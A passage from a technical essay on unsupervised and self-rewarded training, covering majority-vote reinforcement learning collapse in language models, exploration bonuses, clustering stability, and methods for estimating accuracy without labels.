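With β = 1 and η = 0.1, this rate is 0.94, so cutting the remaining share to a tenth of its size takes about 35 updates, compared with two or three full ones. The claimed rate of 0.37 holds only for full updates, which real training doesn't use.

Even full updates start more slowly than that. In the table, the remaining share falls from 60 percent to 36, 17 and then 7, by successive factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. Two inequalities in the printed proof are therefore true only in the limit. Convergence doesn't depend on them, because the majority's share never falls below its starting value, so each update removes at least a fixed fraction of what remains.

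To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems. The most common answer's share rose from between 7 and 15 percent to between 98.5 and 99.8 percent after 50 steps, and the leading answer never changed. But they sampled 1,024 answers per step to reduce chance variation in the vote, while their ordinary runs use eight. If a model gives one answer 40 percent of the time and another 35 percent of the time, the second wins a vote of 1,024 about 3 percent of the time and a vote of eight about 44 percent of the time. When two answers are close in share, chance therefore partly decides the first small vote, and the lead can change in either direction early in training.

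### Early gains and later collapse

In longer runs on many problems, accuracy typically rises and then falls. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever collection it trained on, and after training on two of them it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

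The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed, while the run with correct answers kept improving. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too. Performance also collapsed on one of the easier collections when training continued for more than two passes through the data, so the good results there depended partly on when training stopped.

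He and colleagues found the same pattern with a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tracked "reward accuracy", the share of solutions whose reward matches the one a correct label would have given. When a wrong answer has 40 percent of the vote and the right one 35 percent, only the other 25 percent of solutions get the correct reward. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, reward accuracy is zero. In their runs, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

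He and colleagues tried to prevent this collapse by changing the training settings. Runs with more samples per problem collapsed sooner. Those with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data. A larger sample gives a more reliable estimate of the model's leading answer, but the researchers suggest that it also makes training reinforce that answer more strongly. Splitting each batch into many small updates was worse still, with training collapsing within 20 steps in the extreme case, because the later updates used rewards calculated with an outdated version of the model. With the most stable settings combined, the model lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

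How long a model lasts before collapsing depends heavily on its earlier training. The reward accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B had dropped to almost nothing by step 40, and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A model about the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had first learned from a stronger model's written reasoning stayed above 80 percent throughout. Because these differences are so large, He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to measure how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Within a family, larger models collapsed sooner, perhaps because they fit wrong rewards more quickly. The paper calls eventual collapse inevitable, which is plausible, but runs of limited length can't establish it, especially since one model had not collapsed by the end of its run.

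A doubling of accuracy early in training is also weak evidence that the votes taught a Qwen model any mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which random or even incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, and methods that succeeded with one family of models often failed with another. He et al. cite another explanation, that much of the early improvement comes from learning to write the answer in the expected format.

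In their own experiments, Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models improved on new mathematics and science problems when trained with rewards derived from their own outputs. Llama models did not improve, and Qwen models did not improve on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. The Llama models often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them. Llama-3.2-3B did improve on new problems when it learned from examples with the reasoning written out before training on its own rewards.

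A quickly rising reward can be a bad sign even when the reward is correct. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on only eight problems with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1 percent of its highest reward after 55 steps, and its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps, and its accuracy rose by 29.7 points. The Llama model seems to have mostly memorised the eight problems.

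### One answer for every question

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues gave the answer 1 to every problem. One problem asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Before training, the model began sensibly by working out that it had to consider the squares of the numbers up to 44. After training, it wrote the word "espionage" and a dash, followed by a boxed 1. (The correct answer is 8.)

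Ending every solution to every problem with the answer 1 maximizes the proxy objective, because every vote is then unanimous and every solution gets the full reward. Similarly, a network that gives all pictures the same representation makes all its views agree. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the text before it can be nonsense. Shafayat and colleagues saw both the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jump at the point where accuracy collapsed.

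The convergence theorem doesn't predict this, because it implies that each question settles on its own first majority, which would leave accuracy in the 100-question example at 60 percent. For every question to end at 1, most of the majorities have to change, which violates the theorem's first assumption. The theorem treats each question separately, but in a real model the shared parameters link the questions, as they linked the pictures of foxes and hares.

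A small calculation shows how this could produce a single answer. Suppose that on each of many hard questions, the leading answer has 15 percent of the vote and the number 1 has 10 percent. The leading answers differ from question to question, so their gains don't accumulate. But on a few other questions 1 is the leading answer, and training on those makes it more likely everywhere. If it becomes twice as likely relative to the other answers, it rises to 18 percent on the hard questions and the previous leading answers fall to 14 percent. It then wins the vote on all of them, and every further update strengthens it. On an easy question where the right answer has 80 percent and 1 has 2 percent, the same doubling would hardly matter.

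This would help explain why the harder collection collapsed sooner. Shafayat and colleagues similarly argue that, on hard problems, becoming consistent is easier for the model than learning to solve them. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse within the same number of steps.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that supports the same conclusion. A language model answered each of 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and training rewarded it for agreeing with itself. When the answers collapsed, the model ended up giving the same letter for most of the questions, and its answers to some questions switched to another letter even after they had collapsed. Neither could happen if the model simply settled on its initial majority answer to each question.

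The template answer also depends on the votes changing along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues took one set of votes from the original model and used them as pseudo-labels for the whole run. An answer of 1 to everything would match few of these votes, and training stayed stable, with results similar to the best achieved with changing votes. But training on fixed votes can still fail. He and colleagues collected eight answers to each of 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from them without sampling new ones. Agreement reached 100 percent, and accuracy on the test problems fell to zero. Both the answers and the votes were out of date for almost all of the updates, which may have caused the failure.

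### Rewarding confidence directly

A model can also be rewarded for its confidence in a single solution, without a vote. This is close to the entropy minimisation that Tent applies to images. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its confidence can be measured in several ways. He and colleagues compared four of these measures with majority voting, using the same small model and tuning the settings for each.

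| Reward | What it measures | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whether the final answer matches the most frequent one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | How far the next-token probabilities are from all being equal, on average | Slow decline |
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all the tokens written | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
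| Token-level entropy | How little uncertainty there was about each next token, on average | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours brief answers, whether or not they leave out necessary steps, because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003.

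Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty on length but creates the opposite incentive. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the average log probability is −0.105. If the model then adds 900 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 0.999, the reward rises to −0.011, much closer to the maximum of zero, even though the solution hasn't changed.

He and colleagues argue that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences. Their argument for rewards other than the majority vote is only a proof sketch, and it doesn't cover self-certainty, because a solution can be improbable even when the model's probabilities were far from evenly spread at each step. In the experiments, self-certainty was the least sensitive to the number of samples and to outdated rewards, but it also improved the model least.

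To see whether training corrects mistakes, they then trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They compared the model's most likely solution before and after. For 22 problems, that solution stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. For two problems it went from wrong to right, and for one it went from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the solution with the highest reward was usually correct from early in training, even though the most likely one was not.

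He and colleagues also chose six problems on which the highest reward mostly went to a wrong solution, and trained the model on each one separately. Each time, the model learned to solve two problems that weren't part of the training. This resembles the finding that Tent can improve a model by adapting it only to pictures it misclassifies. But the test was favourable, because these were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The result shows that sharpening can spread to problems where the model already leans towards a correct solution, but not that wrong rewards are generally harmless.

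### How much exploration prevents collapse

An obvious remedy is to reward variety as well as agreement. Researchers call this "exploration" and usually set its strength by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong it must be for a single question with n possible answers.

They start with an agreement reward, which is easier to analyse than a vote. Each answer's reward is its own probability, pᵢ, because this is the chance that another sample will agree with it. Exploration pulls every probability towards 1/n with strength c. The model turns a list of scores into the probabilities, and training changes the score of answer i at the rate

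pᵢ × (pᵢ − A) + c × (1/n − pᵢ)

where A is the average reward, the sum of the squared probabilities. The first term raises answers that are more popular than average. The second lowers any answer above 1/n.

If all n answers are almost equally likely and one is ahead by a small amount d, the first term pushes it up by about d/n and the second pushes it down by c × d. The lead disappears if c is greater than 1/n, which is 0.10 for ten answers.

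If one answer is already well ahead, stopping it takes more. Suppose it has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The two terms balance when

c = n/(n − 1) × M × (1 − M)

The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.28 for ten answers. Above this value, no answer can keep its lead. Between 0.10 and 0.28, the outcome depends on the starting point. The table shows the leading answer's final probability, in percent, for ten answers.

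| Exploration strength, c | Leader starts at 15 percent | Leader starts at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 76 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 10 |

Collapse is therefore easier to prevent early in training. Keeping the leading answer from taking over requires a strength of about 0.14 if its probability starts at 15 percent, and about 0.27 if it starts at 40 percent. But preventing collapse here leaves all ten answers with a probability of 10 percent, which is no more useful than guessing.

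These boundaries also apply only to this reward. For an actual majority vote among 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 when one answer leads and the other nine are equal. A strength that works for one reward can therefore be far too weak for another. Some common remedies, such as sampling at a higher temperature to make the model's choices more random, don't work as exploration. A higher temperature changes how fast this idealised model collapses but not whether it collapses.

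### Why exploration can't correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration of this kind never changes the order of the answers, because it treats them all alike. Two answers with equal probabilities would get identical updates and stay equal from then on. An answer would have to draw level with another before overtaking it, and it would then stay level. If a wrong answer starts at 40 percent and the right one at 35, exploration can keep the right one in the samples but can't move it ahead of the wrong one.

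The proof covers a single question whose scores are separate from those of other questions, and it uses average updates. In a real model, the leading answer can change through luck in small samples or through training on other questions, as it did in the experiment with letters. But these changes don't systematically favour the right answer. To favour it, training needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers, such as the result of a program that checks them.

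Hwang and Hwang also tested exploration on ordinary mathematics problems, where the possible answers aren't known in advance. For these problems, they combined the majority-vote reward with a bonus for rare answers. An answer that appears N times among G samples gets a bonus of −c × log(N/G).

Suppose a model has almost collapsed, so that seven of eight samples give the leading answer and one gives another. With a bonus of strength c, the leading answer's reward is 1 + c × log(8/7) and the other answer's is c × log 8. The rare answer gets more if c × log 7 is greater than 1, so c must exceed 0.51. Many training programs also divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. Here the standard deviation of the votes is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the reward for agreement. A bonus added after the division must be three times as strong, or about 1.55, to have the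 same effect. For a model whose answers are still varied, the calculated threshold is slightly lower, at about 1.38.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems for 200 steps, with eight samples per vote. They had used the correct answers to select the problems so that the model's leading answer was wrong on half of them. A problem counted as collapsed if at least 95 percent of the answers to it were the same. Without a bonus, between 66 and 79 percent of the problems they counted had collapsed by the end, depending on the random seed. At most 2 percent collapsed with a bonus of strength 0.6 added before the division, and between 62 and 77 percent collapsed with the same bonus added after it, a difference that matched the calculation.

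The bonus prevented collapse and kept the model's answers varied, but it also removed most of the accuracy gained by training on the votes. The model was right in 35.4 percent of single attempts before training, 48.1 percent after training without the bonus, and 36.5 percent after training with it. The 48.1 percent is about what sharpening alone would produce, because always giving the answer that was most common before training would be right on half of these problems.

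The benefit of the bonus appears when the model gets many attempts. At least one of 32 solutions was correct on 71.0 percent of the problems with the bonus and 56.1 percent without it, but someone still has to pick out a correct one. When Hwang and Hwang used a separate model trained to judge reasoning to choose among the 32, it picked a correct solution on 56.9 percent of the problems with the bonus and 52.6 percent without it. It did best, at 60.3 percent, with solutions from the model before any of this training.

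The experiment covered one family of models and an unusually difficult selection of problems, so these differences may be larger or smaller in other cases. Varied outputs alone also don't guarantee more improvement. The Llama models that Rahman and colleagues trained kept more varied outputs than the Qwen models throughout training, yet improved less on new problems.

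## Why the errors are hard to detect

Hwang and Hwang needed the correct answers to find that a wrong answer led the vote on half of their problems. People who train a model without labels see only the numbers the training program can calculate. One of these, the majority-vote reward, can rise whether accuracy is rising or falling. In the later stages of the runs by He and colleagues, it rose while accuracy fell.

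Other measurements from the same training run can't reveal these errors by themselves. Suppose two collections contain identical photographs, but an ambiguous animal on snow is a fox in one collection and a hare in the other. A program that never receives the species and starts from the same random seed will produce the same losses, confidences and groups for both collections, but its accuracy will differ. A score computed without labels can therefore be informative about accuracy only if some assumption connects it to the right answers.

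### Silhouette scores

For clusters, a common substitute for labels is the silhouette score. Let a be a point's average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Each point's silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. The score of a whole grouping is the average over all points, and a high score means the groups are compact and far apart.

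In a large collection of the uncropped fox and hare photographs, a grouping by background has a = 2 and b = 10.4 for every picture, which gives a silhouette score of 0.81. A grouping by species has a = 5 and b = 7.4, which gives a score of only 0.32. A user who picks the grouping with the higher score therefore gets groups based on snow and grass again. The score uses the same distances as the clustering, so if those distances give too much weight to the background, the score and the clustering are wrong in the same way.

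The silhouette score can be high even when the data contain no groups. If many points lie evenly along a line and k-means cuts the line in half, the average score is 0.63. A rising score also doesn't mean that accuracy is improving. In Press and colleagues' test-time adaptation experiments, the score almost always rose, even when accuracy fell.

### Why stable clusters can be wrong

Another approach is to repeat the clustering on different samples and see whether the groups change. Von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering stability* that people often choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable results. The reasoning is that a program set to find too many clusters has to split a real group, while one set to find too few has to merge groups, and which groups it splits or merges may vary from sample to sample.

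To measure this, one draws two samples, clusters each, and extends both groupings to the whole population, for example by assigning every point to the nearest centre. Then

instability = average probability that two random points are together in one grouping and apart in the other

where the average is over many pairs of samples. An instability of zero means that the samples always lead to the same groups.

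*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proves that, with large samples, an algorithm can produce similar groupings from different samples even when the number of groups is wrong. The theorem covers algorithms that choose the grouping that minimizes an objective function on their sample, and whose value on the whole population approaches the minimum as the sample grows. If only one grouping minimizes the objective for the population, the difference between groupings from different samples goes to zero, whether or not the number of groups is right. This happens because, with enough data, each sample leads to a grouping whose population value is close to the minimum. When the best grouping is unique, any grouping with nearly the same value must be nearly the same grouping, so different samples give similar results.

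In one example, the points lie evenly on two stretches of a line, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with half the points on each. There are two groups, so k-means with k = 3 has to split one of them. Splitting either group gives the same average squared distance to the nearest center, 0.833, so different samples lead to different splits. The user can correctly take this instability as a sign that k is wrong.

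The warning disappears if one stretch has slightly more points than the other. Suppose the left one has 49 percent of the points and the right one 51 percent. Splitting the right group now gives a mean squared distance of 0.823, and splitting the left one gives 0.843. With 100 points per sample, k-means still splits different groups in two samples about half the time. With 10,000 points this happens about 17 percent of the time, and with 100,000 almost never. Three clusters then look stable, although there are only two groups. Since real data are rarely exactly symmetrical, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is not a suitable tool for choosing the number of clusters. For points spread evenly along a single line, k-means is stable for every k.

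They also conjectured that an algorithm of this kind is always unstable when several groupings tie for the best score, but could prove it only for certain symmetrical data. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later proved this for k-means in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*. In large samples, then, users can tell from stability whether the best-scoring grouping is unique, but not whether it is the one they want.

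Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that a clustering can be stable even when many points lie near its boundaries, although having few points there guarantees low instability. They also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no guaranteed limit on how far the stability measured on a finite sample can be from its true value.

Instability is still a useful warning, since two conflicting groupings can't both be the one the user wants. A stable result is much weaker evidence for a grouping. The wolves on snow formed their own group in all ten of Markoff and colleagues' runs, even though they are not a separate species.

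### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If a model predicts classes, agreement between models can sometimes reveal how accurate they are. Suppose two raters, who may be people or models, answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate raters answer yes-or-no questions independently and agree on 68 percent of them, each rater's accuracy could be 80 percent, because both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent. But raters with 20 percent accuracy would agree equally often, so the user has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

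Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. If both raters always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 100 percent, whatever the true accuracy. Two answers from one language model have a milder form of this problem, even if the program samples them separately. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on 60 percent of the questions, and a 10 percent chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent. Two answers to the same question agree 82 percent of the time, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 90 percent. The answers tend to repeat the same errors, so agreement mainly measures how consistent the model is.

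The formula also assumes that the raters are equally accurate. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and an agreement of 0.68 fits 0.9 and 0.725 as well as it fits 0.8 and 0.8. A third rater resolves this, because there are then three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. If c₁₂ is twice the agreement between raters 1 and 2, minus 1, and the others follow the same pattern, then

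(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

For agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.9. The other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. The calculation still assumes that the raters' errors are independent, that each rater does better than chance, and that each is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no.

Knowing how common each class is can replace the other raters. Balasubramanian (2010), in *Learning Without Labels and Nonnegative Tensor Factorization*, gives a formula for one classifier with two classes that is equally accurate on both. If the share of class 1 in the population is p and the classifier assigns a share q of the examples to class 2, then

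accuracy = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 80 percent of patients are healthy and a classifier calls 32 percent ill. Assuming it is equally accurate on both classes, we can estimate its accuracy as (0.8 − 0.32)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 80 percent. The formula doesn't work when half of the patients are healthy, because such a classifier then calls half of them ill whatever its accuracy. The estimate can also be badly wrong when the classifier is better at one class than the other. If 80 percent of patients are healthy, a program that calls a random 20 percent of all patients ill has an estimated accuracy of 100 percent but a true accuracy of 68 percent. Balasubramanian points out that the estimate is sometimes negative, which at least shows the user that an assumption is false.

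The same thesis combines several classifiers, assuming that their errors are independent within each class. This assumption is weaker than assuming independent predictions, since two accurate classifiers will naturally agree. Balasubramanian reports that it often gave adequate estimates on real data. He also describes models that allow for related errors, but they have more unknowns, which makes the accuracies harder to estimate.

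### The three-view condition

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) extend the idea of three raters to a single model and to losses that depend on its confidence. They assume that each input has three parts, or "views", that are independent given the true class. For a patient, these might be a scan, a blood test and a questionnaire. The model must also combine the views in a suitable way, for example by scoring each class from each view and adding the three scores.

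Within one class, the average product of the scores from two views equals the product of their averages, because the views are independent. Across all the unlabelled examples, the average product is the average of these class values, weighted by how common each class is. With three views, the averages of the single scores and of the products of pairs and triples give enough equations to recover the class proportions and the average scores in each class. The model's expected loss follows from those. Two views don't give enough equations, just as two raters with different accuracies didn't.

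The result is surprising because it requires little else. It holds even if the model is badly wrong and the new data are very different from the training data. The number of unlabelled examples needed for a given precision grows, in practice, roughly with the cube of the number of classes, but it does not depend on the number of parameters. It also grows when one class is rare or when the model's scores hardly distinguish two classes. If the views contain no information about the class, no number of examples is enough.

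Like the unsupervised search for truth in a language model's activations, the method can't determine which class is which. It therefore reports the lowest loss that any naming of the classes would give, which Steinhardt and Liang call the "optimistic risk". This risk equals the true loss only if the model's predictions already match the right names on average.

They tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered to satisfy the condition. They made each picture by combining every third pixel from each of three pictures of the same digit, chosen at random. They trained a model on 10,000 such pictures and accurately estimated its loss on test pictures whose brightness they had distorted to varying degrees. They also used the method to retrain the model on the unlabelled test pictures. The retrained model did worse than the original when the distortion was slight, but when it was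 strong, the retrained model did almost as well as one trained on labelled pictures of the same kind.

This confirms that the method works when the condition holds, but ordinary pictures would rarely satisfy it. If a fox stands on snow, all three parts of the photograph probably contain snow, so a model that associates snow with hares will get the same wrong answer from each part. Steinhardt and Liang offer a partial solution that requires the views to be independent only within a finer subclass, such as one way of writing the digit 4, but the model's scores then have to distinguish the subclasses too. Steinhardt and Liang leave open how dependent the views can be before an estimate becomes unreliable.

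### Accuracy after the data change

In a common, less extreme situation, the user can measure the model's accuracy on labelled examples from the past but wants to know its accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is not enough to determine this accuracy for every possible classifier. Doing so also requires an assumption about how the data changed that fixes the probability of each class for each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy and building that classifier are, in general, equally hard.

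The same unlabelled data can be consistent with two different accuracies for a classifier. Suppose half of a clinic's past patients had flu, and 90 percent of those with flu coughed, compared with 30 percent of the others. A classifier that diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs was right for 80 percent of these patients. This month, 84 percent of patients cough, up from 60 percent.

Perhaps flu has become more common. If patients with flu are as likely to cough as before, and so are patients without it, 90 percent of patients must now have flu, and the classifier is right 88 percent of the time. Or perhaps the clinic attracts more people who cough, and a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before. The classifier is then right 77 percent of the time. The user would see the same coughs in both cases. If smoke from a nearby fire is making healthy people cough, accuracy could be lower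 still. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that no single method can work for every kind of change.

The paper nevertheless proposes a method that often works, average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC uses the labelled old data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the model's error rate. If the model was wrong on 10 percent of the old examples and 10 percent had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25 percent of the new examples fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate on the new data is 25 percent.

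The table compares ATC with two other estimates, the model's average confidence and one based on the disagreement between two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. The figures are the average gap between true and estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after an adjustment that makes confidence match accuracy more closely on the old data.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
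|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected pictures | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pictures | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the new pictures show kinds of animal or object that were missing from the training data, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. All three estimates are much worse for these pictures, and unfamiliar inputs give a user the most reason to doubt a model. The networks used for the disagreement estimate learned from the same examples, so they probably share many mistakes.

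Labels from other kinds of change can reduce the error in an estimate, but they don't remove it. Garg and colleagues used labelled pictures of familiar subgroups to calibrate an estimate based on the change in average confidence. On new subgroups of living things, calibration cut the estimate's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still worse than ATC without such calibration. These results are from 2022 and newer networks may give better estimates, but the impossibility proof doesn't depend on the network.

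### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose ranking language models by how long they can train on majority-vote rewards before collapsing. This method also needs labels, though the paper describes it as not needing them. Its indicator, the Model Collapse Step, is the first training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. He and colleagues measured it for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models with a later collapse step gained more on a set of competition problems when trained with correct answers. They report that the collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in 256 attempts with its success rate in one.

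The experiments used settings that make models collapse sooner, to save computing power. Three models collapsed after 14, 19 and 22 steps, and the other four after 112, 128, 172 and 195. Because the gap between the two groups is so wide, a strong correlation across all seven models may be weak evidence of how well the indicator ranks similar models.

By the paper's count, these runs took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with correct answers, which is 5.6 times as many. The 1.19 billion figure is based on 32 problems per step. If these runs used the paper's default of 64, the ratio would be 2.8.

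Although the training doesn't require labels, calculating reward accuracy does, because this measure compares the rewards with those that correct labels would give. Without labels, He and colleagues could still track the majority-vote reward, the uncertainty and length of the model's outputs, and the distance from the original model. None of these fully replaces reward accuracy. For instance, if all eight answers to a problem are the same, the majority-vote reward is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

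Some collapses are visible without labels. When Shafayat and colleagues' model answered 1 to every problem, anyone reading the answers could have noticed. A program could count how many problems share the same majority answer and raise an alarm when the number jumps. This count might replace the 1 percent threshold on reward accuracy, which requires labels. Every problem with a correct majority answer has a reward accuracy of 100 percent, so an average below 1 percent means that the majority is wrong on more than 99 percent of the problems. Giving the same answer to everything is one of the likelier ways for that to happen. But the count would miss a model that settles on a different wrong answer to each problem, and it would need testing against the labelled threshold.

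A few labels would be enough to recognise a collapse this severe. If the majority were still right on 10 percent of problems, there would be about a 0.5 percent chance of it being wrong on all 50 problems in a random sample.

### What a small labelled sample adds

Labelling a random sample of the new data gives an estimate of accuracy that doesn't depend on independent errors, stable classes or well-calibrated confidence. If the true accuracy is a and the sample has n examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

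√(a × (1 − a) / n)

and about 95 percent of samples give a result within roughly two standard errors of the truth.

| True accuracy | 95 percent range, 100 labels | 95 percent range, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 80 percent | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| 95 percent | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points |

The error in an accuracy estimate from a random sample of labels doesn't depend on the model's size, or on the size of the unlabelled dataset if it is large. When the true accuracy is between 50 and 80 percent, 100 labels give an average error of 3 to 4 points. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy without labels for the new data, had a smaller error than that on the new ImageNet pictures and the Amazon reviews. On new subgroups its error was three to five times that of 100 labels, and a user without labels wouldn't know which case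 applied.

A hundred labels are too few to detect small declines. Merialdo's tagger, first trained on all the tagged sentences, fell from 97.0 to 95.2 percent accuracy after ten rounds of EM. In a sample of 100 words, that means about three mistakes before and five after, a difference that could easily be chance. In 1,000 words, it means about 30 and 48, which is much clearer evidence of a decline.

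The estimate is also too optimistic if the user chose the model with the same labels used to estimate its accuracy. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make unrelated mistakes. On 100 labelled examples, the best of them will by luck score about 87 percent on average. Testing the chosen model on a fresh labelled sample would correct this. The labelled examples also have to come from the data on which people will use the model, and the labels have to mark the categories the user wants. If someone labels photographs by background, a model that groups them into snow and grass will score perfectly, even if the user needed different categories.

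Random samples provide little information about rare groups. If a group makes up 1 percent of the data, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of it. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten members, and if the model is right on half of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on that group is about ±31 points. Even if the model were wrong about every member, its overall accuracy would fall by only one point.

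The user can label extra examples from a rare group, but only if they know the group exists and can find its members. Explanation methods such as BiLRP can help the user decide where to look. Labelling the examples on which the model is least confident also helps, but not with mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

This problem is worst for anomaly detectors, because anomalies are rare by definition. Suppose 100 of a factory's 100,000 products are defective, and the detector flags 1,000 products, including 50 of the defective ones. Inspecting 100 of the flagged products would show roughly how many alarms are false. But the other 50 defects are among the 99,000 products that the detector passed, and inspectors would have to check about 5,900 of those at random for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. Tracking the number of alarms doesn't help much either. Kauffmann and colleagues'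 detector missed more defects when new resizing software was used. A factory without labels could have mistaken the resulting drop in alarms for an improvement in its products.

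## Conditions under which training without labels is reliable

A labelled sample shows how well a model works after training, but users also want to know beforehand whether training without labels is likely to succeed. Researchers have found several conditions that make success more likely. Most concern how the data relate to the task, or how the wrong labels relate to each other, so unlabelled data alone can seldom confirm that they hold.

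### When the structure of the data matches the task

The best-known condition is the cluster assumption. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) discusses a formal version, which considers only the places where the data are denser than a chosen level. Within each connected region of those places, every point must have the same best label. A program could then find the regions without labels and use a few labels to name them.

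Many methods rely on a looser version and put the boundary between two classes where the data are sparsest. This can go wrong even if each class forms a single cluster. In one of the paper's examples, half the points come from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half from one with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The best boundary is at 1.66, where the two curves cross, and it misclassifies 8.5 percent of the points. The data are sparsest at 2.36, and a boundary there misclassifies 10.7 percent. (The paper gives 0.17 and 0.21 because it adds the two classes' error rates instead of averaging them.) In another example, both standard deviations are 1 and the averages are 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, where the data are densest.

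*Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman et al., 2003) shows that adding unlabelled data can raise a good classifier's error in situations where adding labelled data would lower it. The paper attributes the harm to bias, the part of the error that comes from the model's assumptions rather than from chance.

The fox and hare photographs show how this can happen. Suppose a program places one centre for foxes and one for hares so as to minimise the average squared distance from the photographs to the centres. It measures each labelled photograph from the centre of its own species and each unlabelled one from the nearer centre. With 100 labelled photographs, the centres end up at the average fox and the average hare, where they classify every animal correctly and the average squared distance is 25. If the user adds 39 unlabelled photographs, a solution that assigns them by background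 has a lower average, 24.96, so the program chooses it. The centres are now so far apart in whiteness that the program classifies every fox on snow as a hare and every hare on grass as a fox, and half of its answers are wrong. Adding more unlabelled photographs would increase this solution's advantage.

Even when unlabelled data help, the benefit may be small. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that knows the distribution of the unlabelled data perfectly. For simple classifiers of points on a line, with a smooth distribution and no assumptions about the labels, they prove that this knowledge cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, such as 2. Even under the formal cluster assumption, they find that the reduction is at most a factor of d, the number of measurements per example. This limit is strict for points on a line but very loose for photographs,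 where d can exceed 100,000.

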